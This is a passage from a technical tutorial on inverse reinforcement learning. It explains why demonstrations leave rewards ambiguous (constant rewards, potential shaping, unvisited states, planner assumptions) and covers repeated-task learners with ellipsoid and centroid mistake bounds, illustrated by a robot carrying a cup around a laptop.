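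On a 40-by-40 grid, Syed and colleagues' program did very well when the data came from the expert's own trajectories. When the states came from a random walk and the expert supplied only the actions, the methods that match occupancy did not reliably improve with more data. The robust method worked in both conditions. It was conservative with small datasets, but discarding rewards that made the expert look far from optimal made it much less so.

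### Which rule to use

Ng and Russell's program suits small problems in which the expert is optimal and the learner knows the whole policy. Its inequalities define exactly which rewards remain possible, and only the final choice among them is arbitrary. Abbeel and Ng's method works with an imperfect expert, and its guarantee is the most useful for someone who just wants the task done, because the guarantee holds for every permitted reward. Syed and colleagues' program is the fastest and can outperform the expert, provided the designer knows whether more or less of each feature is better. Their game is slower but is the better choice when the expert is weak.

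Maximum entropy is the best default for human data. People don't choose the same route every time, and the other three rules don't model how likely each choice is. It is also the only one of the four for which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result bounds the error in the weights themselves. That advantage depends on people choosing in proportion to exponentiated reward, and the always-E expert doesn't choose that way.

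A learner can match the expert's performance without recovering the expert's reward. In Abbeel and Ng's second experiment, one of them drove a simulated car in the middle lane for two minutes, ignoring all other cars, and the learner copied the style successfully. The weights behind its policy penalised the right lane almost twice as heavily as the left, although nothing in the driving style distinguished the two lanes. Similarly, a learner that settles on $w = 2$ and takes the best route does as well as an expert for whom $w = 2.9$, since both choose E. The error in $w$ would matter only on a desk with different routes.

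## Checking which rewards the demonstrations leave possible

Anyone using an inferred reward should check which other rewards would explain the demonstrations equally well. These form the feasible reward set, which depends on what the learner assumes about the expert. Checking four kinds of reward finds most of the alternatives: a constant reward, a reshuffled one, one that differs in places the expert never went, and one that differs for actions missing from the record.

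### Try a constant reward

If the learner assumes that the expert is optimal, a reward of zero everywhere fits any expert's demonstrations, however many there are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that any other constant reward also fits if the process never ends, because every policy then receives the same total reward.

In the cup example the constant has to be zero, because the routes differ in length. A reward of 1 for every step makes L the best route, and a reward of −1 makes S the best.

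Under the maximum-entropy model, demonstrations can provide evidence against a constant reward. A reward of zero gives each route a probability of one third. With a step cost of 1 and $w = 2$, E has a probability of 0.58, so ten trips along E are about 240 times as likely as under the zero reward. If this ratio were close to 1, the demonstrations would provide almost no evidence about the reward.

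### Add a potential

The next check is potential shaping. Assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, keep these numbers bounded, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over the first $T$ steps of a trajectory, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

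The sum telescopes to its first and last terms because the agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure, with the same discount both times. As $T$ grows, the last term, $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$, goes to zero, so the return of every trajectory that starts in $s_0$ changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. All policies' values shift by the same amount, so the same policies remain optimal. For a trip that ends, the proof works if the potential is zero at the end.

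In the cup example, giving the halfway point of L a potential of 10 adds 10 to the reward for the step onto that point and subtracts 10 from the reward for the next step. Every route has the same total reward as before, but someone looking at the reward on a map of the desk would conclude that the human strongly favours that point.

To find out whether two inferred rewards differ only by shaping, average over the next state and try to solve for $\Phi$:

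$$R'(s,a) - R(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) \qquad \text{for every } s, a$$

This linear system has one unknown per state but one equation per state and action, so two unrelated rewards will rarely satisfy it.

### List the states the expert never visited

Suppose the halfway point of L also carries an unknown reward $b$, because something stands there that the human may like or dislike. The expert always takes E. With $w = 2$, E earns $-7$ and L earns $-8 + b$, so E is optimal whenever $b$ is at most 1. If $b$ were larger, the expert would have taken L. The demonstrations set no lower limit on $b$, so it could be $-1000$. If no route leads to a state, they set no upper limit on its reward either.

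A state can also be missing from the record because the learner has seen too few trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, give a bound that helps here. Let $n$ be the number of states the expert visits and $p$ the chance that a single trajectory passes through the rarest of them. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the learner has seen all $n$ states after

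$$N \ge \frac{1}{p}\log\frac{n}{\delta}$$

trajectories. For 100 states, a rarest state that appears in 5% of trajectories, and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 152. With far fewer trajectories than that, a gap in the record may mean nothing.

### Look for actions that leave no trace

Now suppose the robot can grip the cup gently or tightly. Both grips move the cup in exactly the same way, but the tight one carries an effort penalty $c$. A record of states alone is therefore consistent with every value of $c$, including negative ones, which would mean that the expert enjoys squeezing. All methods that imitate from video or from states alone have this limit.

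Recording the actions helps. An optimal expert who grips gently shows that $c$ is at least zero. An expert who chooses actions in proportion to their exponentiated value reveals $c$ exactly, because both grips lead to the same future and the future cancels:

$$c = \log \frac{\pi(\text{gentle})}{\pi(\text{tight})}$$

If the expert grips gently 73% of the time, $c$ is about 1. Potential shaping doesn't change this estimate because it adds the same amount to both actions.

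Some methods assume that the reward depends only on the state, which limits the room for shaping. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, examines the best-known of these, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. It resembles Ho and Ermon's method but splits the discriminator's score into a reward for the state and a potential. Kang shows that the reward part matches the true reward up to a constant if four conditions hold: the true reward depends on the state alone, moves never fail, the states are well enough connected and covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these fails, the ambiguity returns. The first condition fails when the human cares about effort, so it is worth checking whether effort matters in the task before using this method.

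### What the identification theorem leaves open

The exact result concerns an entropy-regularised expert, who maximises the reward plus $\lambda$ times the entropy of their own choices. Let $V(s)$ be the best value attainable from state $s$ under this combined objective, and $Q(s,a)$ the value of taking $a$ first and behaving optimally afterwards. Such an expert takes action $a$ with probability

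$$\pi(a \mid s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\lambda}$$

Since $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted average of $V$ at the next state, taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The policy determines the first term but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that $V$ can be replaced by any function, and that each choice yields exactly one reward, which leads to the observed policy. The last two terms have the form of potential shaping with $\Phi = -V$. The feasible set therefore consists of a single reward and all the rewards that potential shaping can produce from it.

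Abbeel and Ng's grid had 16,384 cells and four moves, so a general reward on it has 65,536 entries, one for each move in each cell. The move probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so an entropy-regularised expert's policy provides three independent numbers per cell, or 49,152 in total. This leaves 16,384 degrees of freedom in the reward undetermined, one per cell.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend the theorem to continuous states and actions with a fixed number of steps. Their version also allows the reward to change arbitrarily wherever the expert has zero probability of going. With finitely many actions, an entropy-regularised expert takes each action with positive probability, so the only states it never reaches are those no policy can reach.

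A perfectly optimal expert leaves a much larger set. In the states the expert visits, the equation becomes

$$R(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') - g(s,a)$$

where $g$ is zero for the expert's action and can be any non-negative number for the others. It measures how much worse each rejected action is, and an expert who never takes those actions gives no indication of that. On the grid, the 49,152 numbers that the policy would have supplied are now free as well, apart from their sign. In the cup example, this is the difference between finding $w = 2$ from how often the expert takes each route and learning only that $w$ lies between 1 and 3.

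The more precise answer depends on the assumed choice rule and also requires the learner to know $\lambda$. For the same data, doubling $\lambda$ doubles every inferred difference between actions.

### Two rewards that disagree after a rewiring

The ambiguity matters once the dynamics change. Suppose a robot starts between two shelves. The left button takes it to shelf A and the right button to shelf B, where pressing either button ends the trip. The discount factor is 0.9, and the expert presses left. Two rewards explain this:

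| Reward | Pressing left at the start | Any step at shelf A | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants shelf A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Likes the left button | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward, pressing left has a value of 0.9 and pressing right has a value of 0. The second reward is the first one after shaping with a potential of 1 at shelf A. If an engineer swaps the wires so that left leads to B, a robot with the first reward presses right and reaches A, whereas a robot with the second presses left and reaches B.

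The telescoping proof holds for any transitions, but shaping can still do harm here because averaging over the next state turned a reward for arriving at A into a reward for pressing left. If the learner had stored it as a reward for arriving at A, then after the rewiring it would have applied to whichever action led there. But demonstrations under the original wiring cannot show whether the expert cares about arriving at A or about pressing left.

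### Vary the conditions, or assume more

The obvious remedy is to watch the expert again after the rewiring. Cao and colleagues prove that observing entropy-regularised experts with the same reward in two environments generally determines that reward up to a constant. The environments must differ enough in their transitions, or the experts in their discount rates, that no shaping except adding a constant leaves behaviour unchanged in both environments. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the exception in terms of potentials: the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same altered reward. In the shelf example, changing only what happens at B would not help, because the left-button reward would still fit both records. If the environments barely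 differ, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward.

The learner can get the same evidence from several experts who work under different conditions. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for identifying the reward from any number of experts, and a weaker condition for a learner that only needs to act well in new environments. It also gives a negative result for problems with exogenous variables, which are parts of the state that the agent's actions don't influence, such as the weather. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh show that a learner that can design environments with any transitions needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. If it must choose from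 a fixed set of environments, greedily picking the most informative one is close to optimal. A learner that acts in a series of new tasks can also narrow the set of possible rewards.

When the expert faces a deadline, the learner can sometimes identify the reward without a second environment. The expert's last choice depends only on the immediate reward and the value of the final state, while earlier choices also depend on the rewards that come later. Cao and colleagues show that comparing behaviour at different times can determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows the value of the final states. When moves never fail, it is enough that the agent can stay put at the start, can reach every state within $d$ moves, and has at least $d + 1$ steps.

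Instead of collecting more observations, economists usually specify the reward of one action, which Kang calls the anchor action, in every state. In a classic study of bus maintenance, the anchor was replacing the engine, with the cost taken as given. The other rewards then follow from the policy, the transitions and the discount factor. Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is true of behaviour in the original environment, but if the anchor's reward is wrong, the learner recovers a shaped version of the true reward, and its predictions may fail when the transitions are rewired.

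Another option is to prefer simple rewards. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that may change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because it can arise at every step. They look for the reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm starts at the deadline and works backwards, extending each interval for as long as one constant reward can explain the behaviour in it, and they prove that this gives the minimum number of changes. For rewards built from a few unknown features, they approximately minimise the number of features. Both methods are sensible if the human's preferences are stable or simple, but they don't settle every ambiguity. In the paper's own example, an agent moves from A to B either because it likes B or because it dislikes A, and both explanations are equally simple.

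### Demonstrators who are still learning

An expert who has finished learning repeats the same policy, and shaping the reward does not change it. Someone who is still practising reacts to the rewards they receive, so two rewards that lead to the same final behaviour can produce different reactions along the way.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) illustrates this with a choice between two actions, each of which yields an apple or a banana with equal probability. A practised demonstrator has no reason to prefer either action, so their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they like. A novice who gets an apple and then repeats the action probably likes apples. In a larger simulation with four states and three actions, Giles and Chan designed four candidate rewards under which a practised demonstrator would behave identically. The learner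 gained no information from 500 of the practised demonstrator's trajectories, but it became practically certain of the true reward when it learned from the less noisy of two simulated novices.

A more specific assumption gives a formula. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the demonstrator improves by gradient ascent, always adjusting their policy in the direction that raises the return fastest. Let $\beta_t$ be the parameters of the demonstrator's policy at stage $t$, $\alpha_t$ the size of the adjustment, $J_t$ the matrix showing how each feature count responds to each parameter, and $\theta$ the reward weights. Then

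$$\beta_{t+1} - \beta_t = \alpha_t J_t \theta$$

Everything except $\theta$ can be estimated from the trajectories, so the learner finds $\theta$ by least squares. The adjustments must vary enough to separate the features. Observing more stages of practice cannot remove all the error, because part of it comes from estimating $J_t$ and shrinks only with more trajectories per stage. Unlike an earlier method, this one does not require the demonstrator to improve at every stage, which is an advantage because people who are learning often get worse for a while.

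### Demonstrators who are known to fall short

Imperfect demonstrators can be just as informative if the learner has a limit on how imperfect they are. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* starts from one such limit $\epsilon_k$ for each demonstrator $k$, and keeps only the rewards under which

$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,x(s,a) - \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,x_k(s,a) \le \epsilon_k \qquad \text{for every } k$$

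where $x_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy and $x$ ranges over all valid occupancies. Each new demonstrator adds a constraint, so the feasible set can only shrink. It certainly shrinks if the newcomer spends enough time on state-action pairs that nobody had visited before and has a small enough limit. The scale of the reward has to be fixed, since otherwise a limit of 1 would have no meaning.

In the cup example, the step cost of 1 fixes the scale. Suppose one person takes S and falls short of the best route by at most 1. The shortfall of S is $w - 1$ when $w$ is between 1 and 3, and larger when $w$ is above 3, so $w$ is at most 2. Suppose a second person takes L, also with a shortfall of at most 1. The shortfall of L is $3 - w$ when $w$ is between 1 and 3, and larger when $w$ is below 1, so $w$ is at least 2. Therefore $w$ is exactly 2. These two suboptimal demonstrations reveal more about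 $w$ than an optimal expert would by taking E, which leaves the whole range from 1 to 3 possible.

This precision depends on tight limits. If both limits were 2, the range would again be 1 to 3. If both were 0.9, no value of $w$ would fit, so the learner would at least know that one of the limits is wrong. Under the general theorem in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, the learner can likewise recover the feasible set of an absent optimal expert if, for every wrong reward, some demonstrator is already close to their limit and would exceed it under that reward. The paper also constructs cases in which maximum-entropy and ranking methods stay wrong by a constant amount, while the limits confine the feasible set as closely as one likes.

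### Picking one reward from the set

Often the learner must act in the new environment without further evidence. Lazzati and Metelli propose that it optimise the average, or centroid, of a set of rewards. Because value is linear in the reward, the resulting policy has the smallest average shortfall over that set. The policy depends on which rewards are averaged. The usual choice, all feasible rewards with entries between $-1$ and 1, favours some expert policies over others before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the values and the advantages of actions, which removes this bias.

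For an optimal expert, the centroid is then 1 for the expert's action in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there. In states the expert never visited, it is 1 divided by the number of available actions. For an entropy-regularised expert, the centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, up to scale, which corresponds to setting $V$ to zero in the identification theorem.

These formulas record what the expert did but contain no goals. Lazzati and Metelli tested them on a 10-by-10 grid where the new environment reversed every arrow, and the resulting policies favoured repeating the demonstrated actions in the states where the expert had taken them. In the shelf example, if the expert also pressed left at the shelf, the centroid after the wires are swapped gives $1 + 0.9 \times \tfrac12 = 1.45$ for pressing left and 0.9 for pressing right. The robot therefore goes to B, which is wrong if the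 expert wanted shelf A. Averaging over every reward the demonstrations permit thus produces something close to copying, so the advantage of inferring a reward has to come from additional assumptions or data.

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, instead choose the smallest reward that fits an entropy-regularised expert, meaning the one with the least mean square when each state and action is weighted by how often the expert visits it. Exactly one reward meets this condition. This makes it good for comparing two experiments, because shaping can no longer make equivalent results look different. If the learner's class of policies contains the expert's and has a limited number of parameters, the squared error in estimating this reward falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the length of the demonstration. Belomestny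 and colleagues are clear that they select a representative and do not remove the ambiguity, since being the smallest does not make a reward more likely to be the one the expert has in mind.

### Reward or planning error

Every remedy so far relies on some account of how the human turns a reward into behaviour. Suppose a person always carries the cup straight over the laptop. They may hardly mind the risk, so that $w$ is below 1, or they may mind it very much but never think about where the cup is going. To help, a robot should take S in the first case and L in the second.

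Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine a person's reward. They describe a person as a pair consisting of a reward and a planner that turns rewards into policies. Many pairs produce the same policy. A planner that maximises $R$ behaves exactly like one that minimises $-R$, and a planner that ignores its reward and follows the observed policy by rote is compatible with any reward. Observing the person in a second environment can usually expose potential shaping, but no number of environments can distinguish maximising $R$ from minimising $-R$, because the two produce the same behaviour in every environment.

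Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of reward and planner does not reliably identify the true one either. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that reproduces the behaviour is a program for the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest such program. Adding a few lines to that shortest program produces a pair in which the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and the planner maximises it. This pair is nearly as short as any pair can be, and it implies that the person never errs. A similar construction implies that the person always does the opposite of what they want. A realistic account of someone who wants a dry laptop and sometimes forgets about it has to describe the forgetting separately, so it may well be longer.

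The usual reply is that modest assumptions about people are enough. A limit on how badly they plan excludes the reversed reward, because under that reward the person would be doing as badly as possible. This limit also restricts $w$. If the person who takes S falls short by at most 1, then $w$ is at most 2 and L cannot be the best route. A different kind of assumption is that people plan the same way across tasks. The learner could then study their errors in a game with a published score and correct for the same errors at the desk.

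Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows that the assumption about the human has to come from outside the behaviour, but not that it must be detailed or hard to justify. The reply shows that a weak assumption can exclude absurd rewards, although the rewards left possible still depend on that assumption. If we let the person who takes S fall short by 6 instead of 1, $w$ can be as high as 5, and L may be the best route after all. No limit on the shortfall excludes the zero reward, because nobody falls short under it.

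Giles and Chan's simulations offer some evidence of how accurate the assumption has to be. On a small grid with 25 candidate rewards, a learner that modelled a novice as a practised demonstrator gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4%, even after 181 trajectories. A learner that modelled the demonstrator as a novice, but had the wrong details for how the demonstrator was learning, usually still did well.

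## Acting in a series of tasks and learning from each mistake

A robot that serves drinks in an office takes different routes across many desks for the same person, who always dislikes it passing over a laptop. Behaviour at a single desk would leave the reward ambiguous, but behaviour across a series of desks can narrow it down. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning, which Amin and colleagues introduced, uses the protocol described earlier, in which the learner acts first and the human demonstrates only when the learner falls short of the best policy by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The learner aims to make few mistakes over the whole series, even if it never finds the exact reward.

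### A fixed reward in changing tasks

In each task the human wants to maximise the sum of two rewards. The first, $\theta$, gives each state a number between −1 and 1, is the same in every task, and is unknown to the learner. The second, $R$, is specific to the task, and the learner knows it. For a self-driving car, $R$ might reward parallel parking, while $\theta$ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. A car that maximised $R$ alone could park perfectly but block in the cars next to it. Tasks share their states, actions and discount factor, but they may start in different places and have different transition probabilities, which the learner also knows. In the cup example, the penalty of 1 per step is the known part and the laptop penalty $w$ is the unknown part.

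Having many tasks with known rewards removes most of the ambiguity. Amin and colleagues prove that two versions of $\theta$ lead to the same optimal policies in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. To distinguish $\theta$ from some other $\theta'$, set $R = -\theta'$. A human with $\theta'$ is then indifferent between all policies, while a human with $\theta$ prefers some states to others and will choose them when offered both. The human's choices also reveal the scale of $\theta$, since someone with $w = 2$ accepts a detour of at most two steps to avoid one laptop step, while someone with $w = 4$ accepts up to four. The learner removes the leftover constant by setting the reward of one reference state to zero. That leaves $d$ unknown numbers, where $d$ is one less than the number of states. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $d$ is the number of features instead.

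### Why a mistake excludes the current estimate

Let $\hat\theta$ be the learner's estimate of $\theta$, $x$ the state occupancy of the policy it proposes, and $x_H$ the occupancy that the human reveals, both normalised to add up to 1. The learner made a mistake, so under the true reward the human's occupancy is better by more than the tolerance:

$$(\theta + R) \cdot (x_H - x) > \epsilon$$

But the learner chose the best policy under its own estimate, so according to that estimate the human's policy is no better:

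$$(\hat\theta + R) \cdot (x_H - x) \le 0$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the task reward:

$$(\theta - \hat\theta) \cdot (x_H - x) > \epsilon$$

The learner knows everything here except $\theta$, so it can discard every candidate $\theta'$ for which $(\theta' - \hat\theta)\cdot(x_H - x)$ is negative. These candidates fill a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through $\hat\theta$. The estimate $\hat\theta$ also fails the inequality, because it makes the left-hand side zero.

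Suppose the learner estimates $w$ at 4 and takes the long route L. A human for whom $w = 2.9$ then shows E. E has one more laptop step than L, so the inequality becomes $4 - w > \epsilon$, which means $w$ must be below 4. A learner that treats E as the best route could narrow $w$ to between 1 and 3, as before, but the weaker inequality is enough to limit the number of mistakes.

### Halving an interval

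With one unknown, the method is a binary search. Suppose the learner knows only that $w$ lies between 0 and 8, and always uses the midpoint of the remaining range as its estimate. In each task it can cross the laptop for one step or take a detour with a known extra penalty. It takes the detour if its estimate of $w$ is higher than that penalty. The true $w$ is 2.9 and the tolerance is 0.02.

| Mistake | Range for $w$ | Estimate | Cost of detour | Learner | Human | Range afterwards |
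|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 3.5 | detours | crosses | 0 to 4 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 2.5 | crosses | detours | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 3 | 2.95 | detours | crosses | 2 to 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 3 | 2.5 | 2.7 | crosses | detours | 2.5 to 3 |
| 5 | 2.5 to 3 | 2.75 | 2.8 | crosses | detours | 2.75 to 3 |

Five mistakes reduce the width of the learner's range from 8 to 0.25. A learner that also used the cost of the detour would do at least as well, because the first correction implies that $w$ is below 3.5. Between these mistakes, the learner may choose well in any number of tasks, which leave its range unchanged.

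After the fifth mistake the estimate is within 0.125 of the truth, so on tasks like these the learner can fall short by at most 0.125. A human who tolerated a shortfall of that size would never need to correct it a sixth time. Each halving of the tolerance allows one more mistake, which is why the tolerance appears inside a logarithm in the general bound.

### The ellipsoid algorithm

With several unknowns, the candidates that remain after a few cuts form an irregular polytope, and its middle is hard to compute. Amin and colleagues enclose the candidates in an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, whose centre is always available:

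1. Start with the smallest ball that contains all candidate rewards. It has radius $\sqrt d$ and its centre is at zero.
2. In each task, take the centre as $\hat\theta$, compute the best policy for $\hat\theta + R$, and propose it.
3. If the human accepts the policy, leave the ellipsoid as it is.
4. If the human demonstrates, cut the ellipsoid through its centre and discard the half that the demonstration rules out.
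5. Enclose the other half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and use its centre as the new estimate.

Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, give the update in step 5 explicitly. Describe the ellipsoid by its centre and a matrix $Q$, as the set of $\theta'$ with $(\theta' - \hat\theta)^\top Q^{-1} (\theta' - \hat\theta) \le 1$. At the start, $Q$ is $d$ times the identity matrix. Write $v = x_H - x$ and rescale it to $g = v / \sqrt{v^\top Q v}$. Then, for $d$ of 2 or more,

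$$\hat\theta \leftarrow \hat\theta + \frac{1}{d+1}\, Q g, \qquad Q \leftarrow \frac{d^2}{d^2-1}\left(Q - \frac{2}{d+1}\, Q g g^\top Q\right)$$

The centre moves towards rewards that favour the human's behaviour. The ellipsoid becomes narrower in the direction of $g$ and slightly wider in the others, so it readmits some candidates already ruled out. With two unknowns, the first mistake rules out half of the starting circle, but the new ellipse still has 77% of the circle's area. In general, each mistake multiplies the volume by at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$, so progress is slow when $d$ is large.

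### How many mistakes are possible

The shrinking has to end, because the algorithm never discards a candidate close to the truth. If it discards $\theta'$, then $(\theta' - \hat\theta)\cdot v < 0$. Combining this with the inequality for the true reward gives $(\theta - \theta') \cdot v > \epsilon$. The entries of $v$ have absolute values that add up to at most 2, so $\theta'$ must differ from $\theta$ by more than $\epsilon/2$ in at least one entry. All closer candidates survive, and among them is always a ball of radius $\epsilon/4$. Comparing the volume of that ball with the starting volume limits the number of mistakes $M$:

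$$M \le 2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon}$$

This holds for any number of tasks in any order, even if an adversary picks each task after seeing how the learner behaved in the earlier ones. It doesn't depend on the number of available policies. It requires that every entry of $\theta$ lie between −1 and 1, that the absolute values of each policy's occupancies or feature counts sum to at most 1, and that the human always reveal the occupancy of an optimal policy.

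For 10 unknowns and a tolerance of 0.01, the bound is 1,571 mistakes. On Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells, a learner with a separate unknown for nearly every cell could make up to 5.8 billion mistakes, while one that used the grid's 64 regions as features could make up to about 67,000. Reducing the reward to a few features therefore matters at least as much here as it does when learning from demonstrations.

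Amin and colleagues also prove that in the worst case any learner, even a randomized one, makes at least on the order of $d \log(1/\epsilon)$ mistakes. They draw each entry of $\theta$ at random and have an adversary ask about one entry at a time. In each task the learner either accepts or declines one unit of some feature, and $R$ is set so that both choices are equally likely to be right given what the human has revealed so far. The learner is therefore wrong about half the time, and each task halves the remaining range for one entry. For 10 unknowns and a tolerance of 0.01, their proof gives at least 12.5 mistakes on average.

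The upper bound exceeds the lower one by roughly a factor of $d$, mostly because of the ellipsoid. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) instead cuts through the centroid (centre of gravity) of the remaining candidates. Grünbaum's theorem guarantees that any such cut removes at least $1/e$ of the volume, about 37%, in any number of dimensions. The argument above then gives an upper bound of about $2.2\, d \log(4/\epsilon)$, or 130 mistakes in the same example, which matches the lower bound up to a constant. However, exact centroids are slow to compute in many dimensions, whereas the ellipsoid update takes a few matrix multiplications.

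All these figures are worst cases. The original paper has no experiments, and reviewers of Amin and colleagues' paper asked for empirical results and a concrete example. One reviewer found it hard to judge whether the approach would be practical for interesting problems.

### When the learner can choose the tasks

A learner that can set its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. In Amin and colleagues' design, every state except the reference state offers two actions, staying put or moving to the reference state, where the total reward is zero. The starting state is random. If the human's occupancy of state $s$ is zero, the human prefers to leave it, so $\theta(s) + R(s)$ is at most zero. Otherwise the sum is at least zero. The learner sets $R(s)$ to minus the midpoint of its current range for $\theta(s)$ in all states at once, so a single demonstration halves every range.

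Seven demonstrations are enough to find every entry to within 0.01, whether there are ten states or ten thousand. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, whose adversary let the learner ask about only one entry at a time. However, the human has to demonstrate in every task, and the tasks are artificial exercises rather than work anyone needs done.

The earlier paper *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does the same without task rewards, by changing only the transitions. The learner first finds the best and worst states through knockout rounds of pairwise comparisons. For every other state, it then offers the human a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The odds at which the human is indifferent give that state's position on a scale from worst to best. Without a known reward for comparison, this scale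 has no fixed unit or zero point.

Few learners can change transitions so freely. The same paper simulates a more realistic case, in which an agent acts on a 10-by-10 grid and the learner can build walls. One cell is worth 10, five cells are worth 1, and the rest are worth nothing. When the learner saw the agent's complete policy in only one maze, its largest error on any cell averaged more than 5, even with the best combination of maze and settings. The learner therefore could not reliably separate the large reward from the small ones.

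In between, the learner may have a fixed environment but a free choice of $R$. The result then depends on how much the available policies differ. If they all have the same total for some combination of features, the weight on that combination never affects a choice, and the learner cannot find it. To measure the variety, Amin and colleagues subtract the average feature counts from those of each of $K$ policies and take the smallest singular value of the resulting table, which is small when the policies barely differ in some direction. Call it $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above zero, some sequence of task rewards, of length at most of order $d^2 \log(d/\epsilon)$, brings every weight to within

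$$\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{(K-1)/2}}{\sigma}$$

provided that ties between policies resolve in the most informative way. For the three cup routes, with counts (4, 2), (5, 1) and (8, 0), $\sigma$ is about 0.36. The learner could therefore find both the step cost and the laptop penalty to within $2.8\epsilon$, without ever moving the laptop.

### Why the mistakes can stop too early

When a learner doesn't choose its tasks, it can stop making mistakes long before it knows the reward. If every task is the original cup desk, one demonstration of E is enough for it to act well forever, and a learner that settles on $w = 2$ never learns that the true value is 2.9. It would make a mistake at a new desk where avoiding one laptop step means giving up 2.5 extra steps' worth of reward. A wrong estimate can also go uncorrected if the tasks differ but never involve some state, or if the shortfalls it causes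 are always below the tolerance.

Amin and colleagues prove a partial converse. If no possible task could make the learner err again, then every entry of its estimate is within $\epsilon$ of the truth. Suppose one entry were off by more than $\epsilon$. In a task with $R = -\hat\theta$, all options would look equally good to the learner. If the options were one unit of the corresponding feature or nothing, their true values would differ by more than $\epsilon$, and the learner could pick the worse one.

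But the learner cannot check this condition from its own record, because a long run without mistakes may only mean that the tasks were easy. The bound limits how many mistakes the learner will make, but not when it will make them. With 10 unknowns, the learner might make ten mistakes in its first week and the eleventh after a million successful tasks. This hardly matters to someone who wants help with a stable set of chores, but someone who plans to use the inferred reward in a new setting should first test the learner on deliberately unusual tasks.

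### Limiting the total shortfall

Counting mistakes also ignores shortfalls below the tolerance. A learner that falls short by just under 0.01 on each of a million tasks makes no mistakes but loses almost 10,000 in total. Work on a closely related problem, called contextual recommendation or online inverse linear optimisation, limits that total instead of the number of mistakes. Gollapudi and colleagues give the example of a navigation service that recommends a route, sees which route the user takes, and has to work out how the user weighs travel time, traffic and turns. The learner sees the human's choice after every task but is not told whether it made a mistake.

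Gollapudi and colleagues used centroid cuts to keep the total shortfall over $T$ tasks to the order of $d \log T$. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) explains that the main idea is in effect to set the tolerance at $1/T$, so that the shortfalls smaller than this add up to at most 1. The paper also replaces the centroid with an update that takes less computation, for a total of order $d \log(T/d)$.

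*Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) removed the dependence on the number of tasks $T$ and reached the best possible growth in the number of features $d$. If the human's weights and each option's features form vectors of length at most 1, the total shortfall never exceeds $12.75\sqrt d$. For 10 features that is about 40, while the shortfall on a single task is at most 2. No learner can guarantee a total below $\sqrt d$. If each weight is $1/\sqrt d$ with a random sign, and each of $d$ tasks offers a choice between plus and minus one unit of a different feature, the learner guesses wrong half the time and loses $2/\sqrt d$ each time, for a total of $\sqrt d$ on average.

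Gupta and colleagues' learner moves its estimate in the direction $x_H - x$ after each task, rather than discarding candidates. It records the directions it has explored, so that it takes long steps in new directions and short ones in familiar directions. Earlier versions never deleted anything from this record, so they had to make each entry small, which made them worse by a factor of $\sqrt d$. Gupta and colleagues delete an entry once the estimate has moved far enough from where it was when the learner added that entry.

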